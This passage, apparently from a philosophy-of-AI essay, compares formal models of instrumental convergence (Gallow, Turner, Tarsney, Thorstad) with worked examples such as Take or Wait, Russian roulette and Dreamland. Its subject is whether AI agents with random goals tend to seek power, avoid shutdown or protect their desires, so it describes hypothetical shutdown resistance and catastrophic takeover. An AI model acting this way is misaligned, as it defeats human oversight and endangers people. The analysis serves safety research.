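Critics have replied online that the agent makes its mistake on the first day, when it decides not to press the button even though it still wants a blue wall and knows it won't get one this way. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of a means you will need, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent never fails at a goal it still has. This exception is hard to defend, because whether a choice is rational depends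 on what the agent wants and expects when it chooses, not on its later indifference.

The timing argument also assumes that irrationality must occur at a particular moment. Andreou (2023), which predates the timing argument, discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. If Tenenbaum is right, the painter could be irrational over the two days as a whole.

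Whether the objection works against Gallow's result depends on what instrumental rationality means. In his model, the agent uses its present desires to judge every world, including worlds where its desires have changed. If it likes those worlds less, changing its desires has lower expected utility and is irrational by definition. The objection therefore doesn't change the probability of 2/3 for anyone who accepts expected utility theory. Someone who accepts only the narrower standard of means-rationality can still say that an agent may give up its goals without being irrational.

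### From three biases to catastrophe

Gallow concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. He considers how each bias might lead an agent to eliminate humanity and finds a gap in each argument.

An agent biased against leaving things to chance won't necessarily favor getting rid of people, even though a world without them might be more predictable. The bias applies to the whole plan, including the attempt to get rid of them. If the plan depends on how people respond, and their response is hard to predict, it may leave more to chance than the alternatives.

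People might also threaten the agent's survival, and therefore its future choices. But other agents force decisions on us all the time, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. A bias towards more choices also differs from a bias towards survival, since a risky act such as Russian roulette can lead to more choices if the agent survives.

The bias towards keeping one's desires comes closest to Bostrom's worry. An agent with this bias may refuse to let people shut it down to change its desires, and it may see people as a lasting threat. Gallow replies that people could also help the agent get what it wants, depending on what that is, and that other biases may outweigh this one in a complex decision.

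He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they like round numbers. But they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000. In the same way, an AI might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be unlikely to do either.

Tarsney formally draws a similar distinction. In a choice between two actions, a "strictly" convergent goal makes a random agent more likely to choose one of them, while an "absolutely" convergent goal makes it almost certain to. Calling catastrophe the default outcome would require much more than the minimum for strict convergence.

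The warning is correct about single acts, but many different acts would count as catastrophic. Someone picking a number is unlikely to pick any particular round number, but may well pick one of them. If a large share of an agent's plans would harm humanity, catastrophe could be likely even though each plan is improbable. Gallow's propositions don't establish how large that share is.

The same gap affects his verdict that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false". He bases it on the claim that, for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not. But Bostrom and Gallow both word the thesis as a claim about what agents are likely to pursue, so it allows for many exceptions. To refute it, Gallow would have to show that the exceptions are common, which would require a probability distribution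 over decisions that he doesn't have.

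## Where the two models agree and where they part

Neither paper works through the other's examples, so comparing them means putting the same decisions into both models.

### Take or Wait

Gallow illustrates the bias towards more choices with a game called Take or Wait. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, and the agent must take the last one if it reaches the tenth day. If the prizes' values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each prize is equally likely to be the best, so taking the first prize is best with probability 1/10 and waiting is best with probability 9/10.

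In an MDP, the ten prizes become ten terminal states. An average-optimal agent ignores the days it spends waiting and heads for the prize with the highest reward, so waiting is again optimal with probability 9/10. Turner's theorems normally compare the members of an orbit, but this orbit has only one member, because rearranging independent draws from the same distribution doesn't change the distribution. The claim about "most" members therefore reduces to the claim that waiting is at least as likely to be optimal as taking the first prize.

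The two models stop matching once the MDP agent discounts future rewards. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and waiting days give no reward, waiting is optimal about 64% of the time when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 42% when it is 0.7. Gallow's desire functions can also represent impatience, but his random sampling gives every world the same expected value, so early prizes are no better on average.

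### One plan against many

Under Proposition 3, an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This is consistent with a 9/10 probability of waiting, because when the agent chooses among contingency plans, the acts are complete plans. "Take the first prize" beats "wait, then take the second" half the time, and the same is true of any other pair of the ten plans. But nine of those plans begin with waiting, and the agent waits if any of the nine is best. Turner and colleagues compare first actions, so they count everything that an action leaves open.

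A commenter on the online draft of Gallow's paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, also pointed out that any two sequences of actions could be evenly matched even when almost all the best sequences begin with the same action. The commenter suggested applying Gallow's 1/n test to first actions instead of whole sequences. Gallow already reasons this way about Take or Wait.

Gallow's Proposition 3 implies a weak result against shutdown, though the paper doesn't state it. If shutting down immediately leaves no later choices, it is a single plan, so the 50% limit on any one act applies to it, however large a part chance plays. Turner's Corollary 6.14 is the counterpart for average-optimal agents.

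In his introduction, Gallow writes that we should not give "better than even odds" to choices that promote the agent's survival. That is correct as a warning about decisions in general, because with only two plans the odds are exactly even, but it isn't correct about every decision. For example, if the first prize in Take or Wait is being switched off, the agent stays on with probability 9/10.

### Probabilities and permutations

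The figure of 9/10 doesn't follow from Gallow's basic conditions alone, because they let some values vary more than others. Suppose the first prize's value varies widely while the other nine stay very close to the mean. The first prize is then best whenever its value is above the mean, so the probability of waiting falls to about 1/2. In Turner and colleagues' framework, this distribution belongs to an orbit with ten members, one for each prize that could have the widely varying value. The probability of waiting is about 17/18 in each of the other nine members, and the average over all ten is 9/10.

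Turner's theorems also cover distributions that Gallow excludes. Suppose we are certain that the agent wants only the first prize. It will take that prize immediately, yet nine of the ten members of the orbit favour waiting. To turn this count into a probability, we would have to treat every member of the orbit as equally likely. Gallow's results are probabilities, but they apply only to observers whose uncertainty meets his conditions.

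Tarsney's definition of a random agent requires equal treatment of outcomes, meaning that rearranging utilities among them doesn't change the probability of the assignment. It also requires that no range of utilities has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume independence, because he wants only assumptions that ignorance of the agent's goals clearly justifies.

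Proposition 3 needs more than equal treatment when chance is involved. Suppose the values are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which produces many small values and a few large ones. One option is a certain outcome, and the other is a gamble with an even chance of two other outcomes, whose values are x and y. Given x and y, the certain outcome is better with probability e^(−(x + y)/2). Averaging over x and y gives (2/3)² = 4/9, so the gamble is better 5/9 of the time. Gallow avoids this imbalance by requiring values to be symmetric around their mean. Turner's theorems don't compare these two options, because no rearrangement of states turns a certain outcome into a gamble.

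### Russian roulette

In Gallow's game of Russian roulette, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play, with a 1/6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most two rounds, it has three plans:

| Plan | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Take the safe option immediately | Alive without playing: 1 |
| Play once, then stop | Dead in round one: 1/6; alive after one round: 5/6 |
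| Play twice | Dead in round one: 1/6; dead in round two: 5/36; alive after two rounds: 25/36 |

Gallow supposes that the agent is equally likely to choose any plan, which makes the probability of playing 2/3. Working from the agent's desires gives nearly the same answer: if the values of the five outcomes are independent draws from one normal distribution, playing is best about 64% of the time. Adding rounds widens the gap, so counting plans exaggerates the bias toward playing. The share of plans that begin with playing approaches 1, but the probability that playing is best levels off at roughly three-quarters, because the agent will probably die before it reaches the later rounds.

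The bias also depends on treating each way of dying or surviving as a different outcome. If the agent cares only about whether it ends up dead or alive, playing is better exactly when it prefers being dead, which has a probability of 1/2. Adding rounds doesn't change this probability, because the extra plans still lead only to death or survival.

Turner's theorems don't apply to the version with five outcomes. The safe option has a guaranteed outcome and every plan that begins with playing is a gamble, so the options after playing can't contain a copy of the safe option. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their similarity condition hard to meet.

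The theorem's conclusion is also false here. Suppose three of the five outcomes have a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. Of the ten possible arrangements, five favour the safe option, four favour playing and one is a tie. An agent that is happy with most outcomes has little reason to gamble once it has a good one. So most reward functions don't favour playing in Turner's sense, even though playing is favoured under a normal distribution.

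With only one "dead" state, one "alive" state, and no limit on rounds, Turner's conditions do hold. An average-optimal agent can reach either state with certainty, since an agent that keeps playing will eventually die. Swapping the two states' rewards reverses the agent's choice, so neither choice is favored more often, which agrees with Gallow's model.

An MDP can also have a separate state for every possible history, so Gallow's preference for grand-world decisions is not an objection to the theorems, though it can change which options they favour. Suppose a robot decides whether to switch itself off, then picks one of two buttons at each of the next ten steps. These picks still count as actions if the robot is off, but they do nothing. If its rewards depend only on what happens, switching off leads to one history, while staying on can lead to 1,024. If the rewards also depend on which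 buttons it picks, both choices can lead to 1,024 histories and neither has an advantage.

Turner has since made this point about utility functions over complete histories of actions and observations. In Gallow's model, a robot that is off makes no further choices, so switching off is still a single plan. This seems the more natural way to describe shutdown.

### Which environments an agent will face

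Turner and colleagues expect many environments to have the symmetries that Theorem 6.13 requires, because physical spaces are often regular. For example, if a robot can freely choose among three similar rooms, its long-run options in any two of them include a copy of those in the third. For any given room, most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal to settle elsewhere.

This is compatible with Gallow's negative claim, which requires only that some decisions produce no bias. Neither paper gives the probabilities over environments needed to work out how often a real agent would face each kind of decision.

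Tarsney assumes less about the environment than Turner and colleagues do. He works with any finite decision tree and any utility function over its final outcomes. He measures power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent improve on each of the other's lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

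Tarsney applies this to several items on Bostrom's list. A living agent can choose to do nothing, and he idealises this choice as giving it the same lottery it would get by dying. An agent with free information can ignore it, so the information never removes an option. He suggests that all-purpose resources could improve an agent's position in every direction, but admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

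The argument about survival works only if doing nothing while alive and being dead count as the same outcome. In a grand-world decision they don't, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. The argument about information has the same weakness, because an agent might prefer not to know.

Tarsney also considers a looser measure that, like Turner's, allows outcomes to be relabelled. A position with more power in this sense is never less likely to be chosen, but is sometimes only equally likely. In his example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Compared with going up, both lotteries move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. The agent therefore goes down exactly when it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which happens half the time, whether going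 down offers one of these lotteries or both.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses an example he calls Dreamland to show how much these results depend on counting outcomes. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep. It can move freely within the network but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the agent's options in any room outside, so most reward functions favour entering Dreamland over entering that room. The same change has a similar effect in Gallow's model. With two rooms outside and eight states in Dreamland, all with independent values from the same distribution, the best outcome is in Dreamland 80% of the time.

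Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept the result, they must also accept that designers can remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but says that making it means giving up the counting argument. If replacing one shutdown state with many barely changes the agent's behaviour, we can't conclude much from shutdown having been a single state.

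The reply seems to me less problematic than Thorstad suggests, because similarity is a matter of degree. Suppose all the values are normally distributed, and those of any two Dreamland states have a correlation of 0.9. The best outcome is then in Dreamland about 47% of the time, and this falls to 33% if the agent values all eight states identically. Extra outcomes in Dreamland still make it more likely to contain the best one, but the effect shrinks as they become more alike. Outcomes in the outside world probably differ in more ways that matter to an agent than different ways of counting sheep do, which is a reason to give them more weight. But this is an assumption about goals that the permutations don't justify.

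### When similar worlds have similar values

The main objection to Gallow's independence condition also concerns similarity. One commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?* suggested replacing independent draws with a Gaussian process, a way of generating random functions that can give nearby points similar values.

With this change, Gallow's Proposition 3 and the limit of 1/2 on the probability of immediate shutdown still hold if every world has the same expected value, because reversing all of the agent's desires around that value produces an equally likely set of desires. Proposition 5 can fail, because an act whose value always lies between those of two others is never best. In Take or Wait, the probability of waiting stays at 9/10 if all ten prizes are equally similar to one another. If the nine later prizes are nearly identical but unlike the first, the probability falls towards 1/2.

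Similarity can also strengthen the case for seeking power, as in another environment proposed in the same discussion. Its state is a list of 1,000 numbers, which the agent can edit over a million time steps. The agent can also gather resources, improve its technology or enhance its own cognition, all of which give it more control later. The commenter expected most random goals to favour doing these things early. Gallow couldn't say whether the bias towards more choices or the bias against chance would be stronger in this example.

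The commenter then proposed a version that removes both biases. It involves no chance, and better technology increases the size of each edit from 0.01 to 0.1 without changing the number of available actions. The commenter thought larger edits were clearly an advantage.

Under Gallow's assumptions, improving technology has no advantage as a first action. Suppose the agent can start with one of 2,000 edits, one up and one down for each of 1,000 numbers, or with a single action that improves technology. Every first action leaves the same number of complete histories open. If the values of those histories are independent draws from one normal distribution, each first action is best with probability 1/2,001.

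The result changes if similar histories have similar values. In one example, a weak agent can reach positions −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and a strong agent can reach −10, 0 and 10. If the values are drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a 40% chance that only the weak agent can reach the best of the five positions and a 40% chance that only the strong agent can. If instead the three central positions have almost the same value and the two distant ones have independent values, one of the distant positions is best about two-thirds of the time, so the strong agent usually does better even though both agents have three options. The commenter conceded that the advantage of larger edits would "depend a little" on the distribution over desires, but in this example the advantage depends almost entirely on that distribution.
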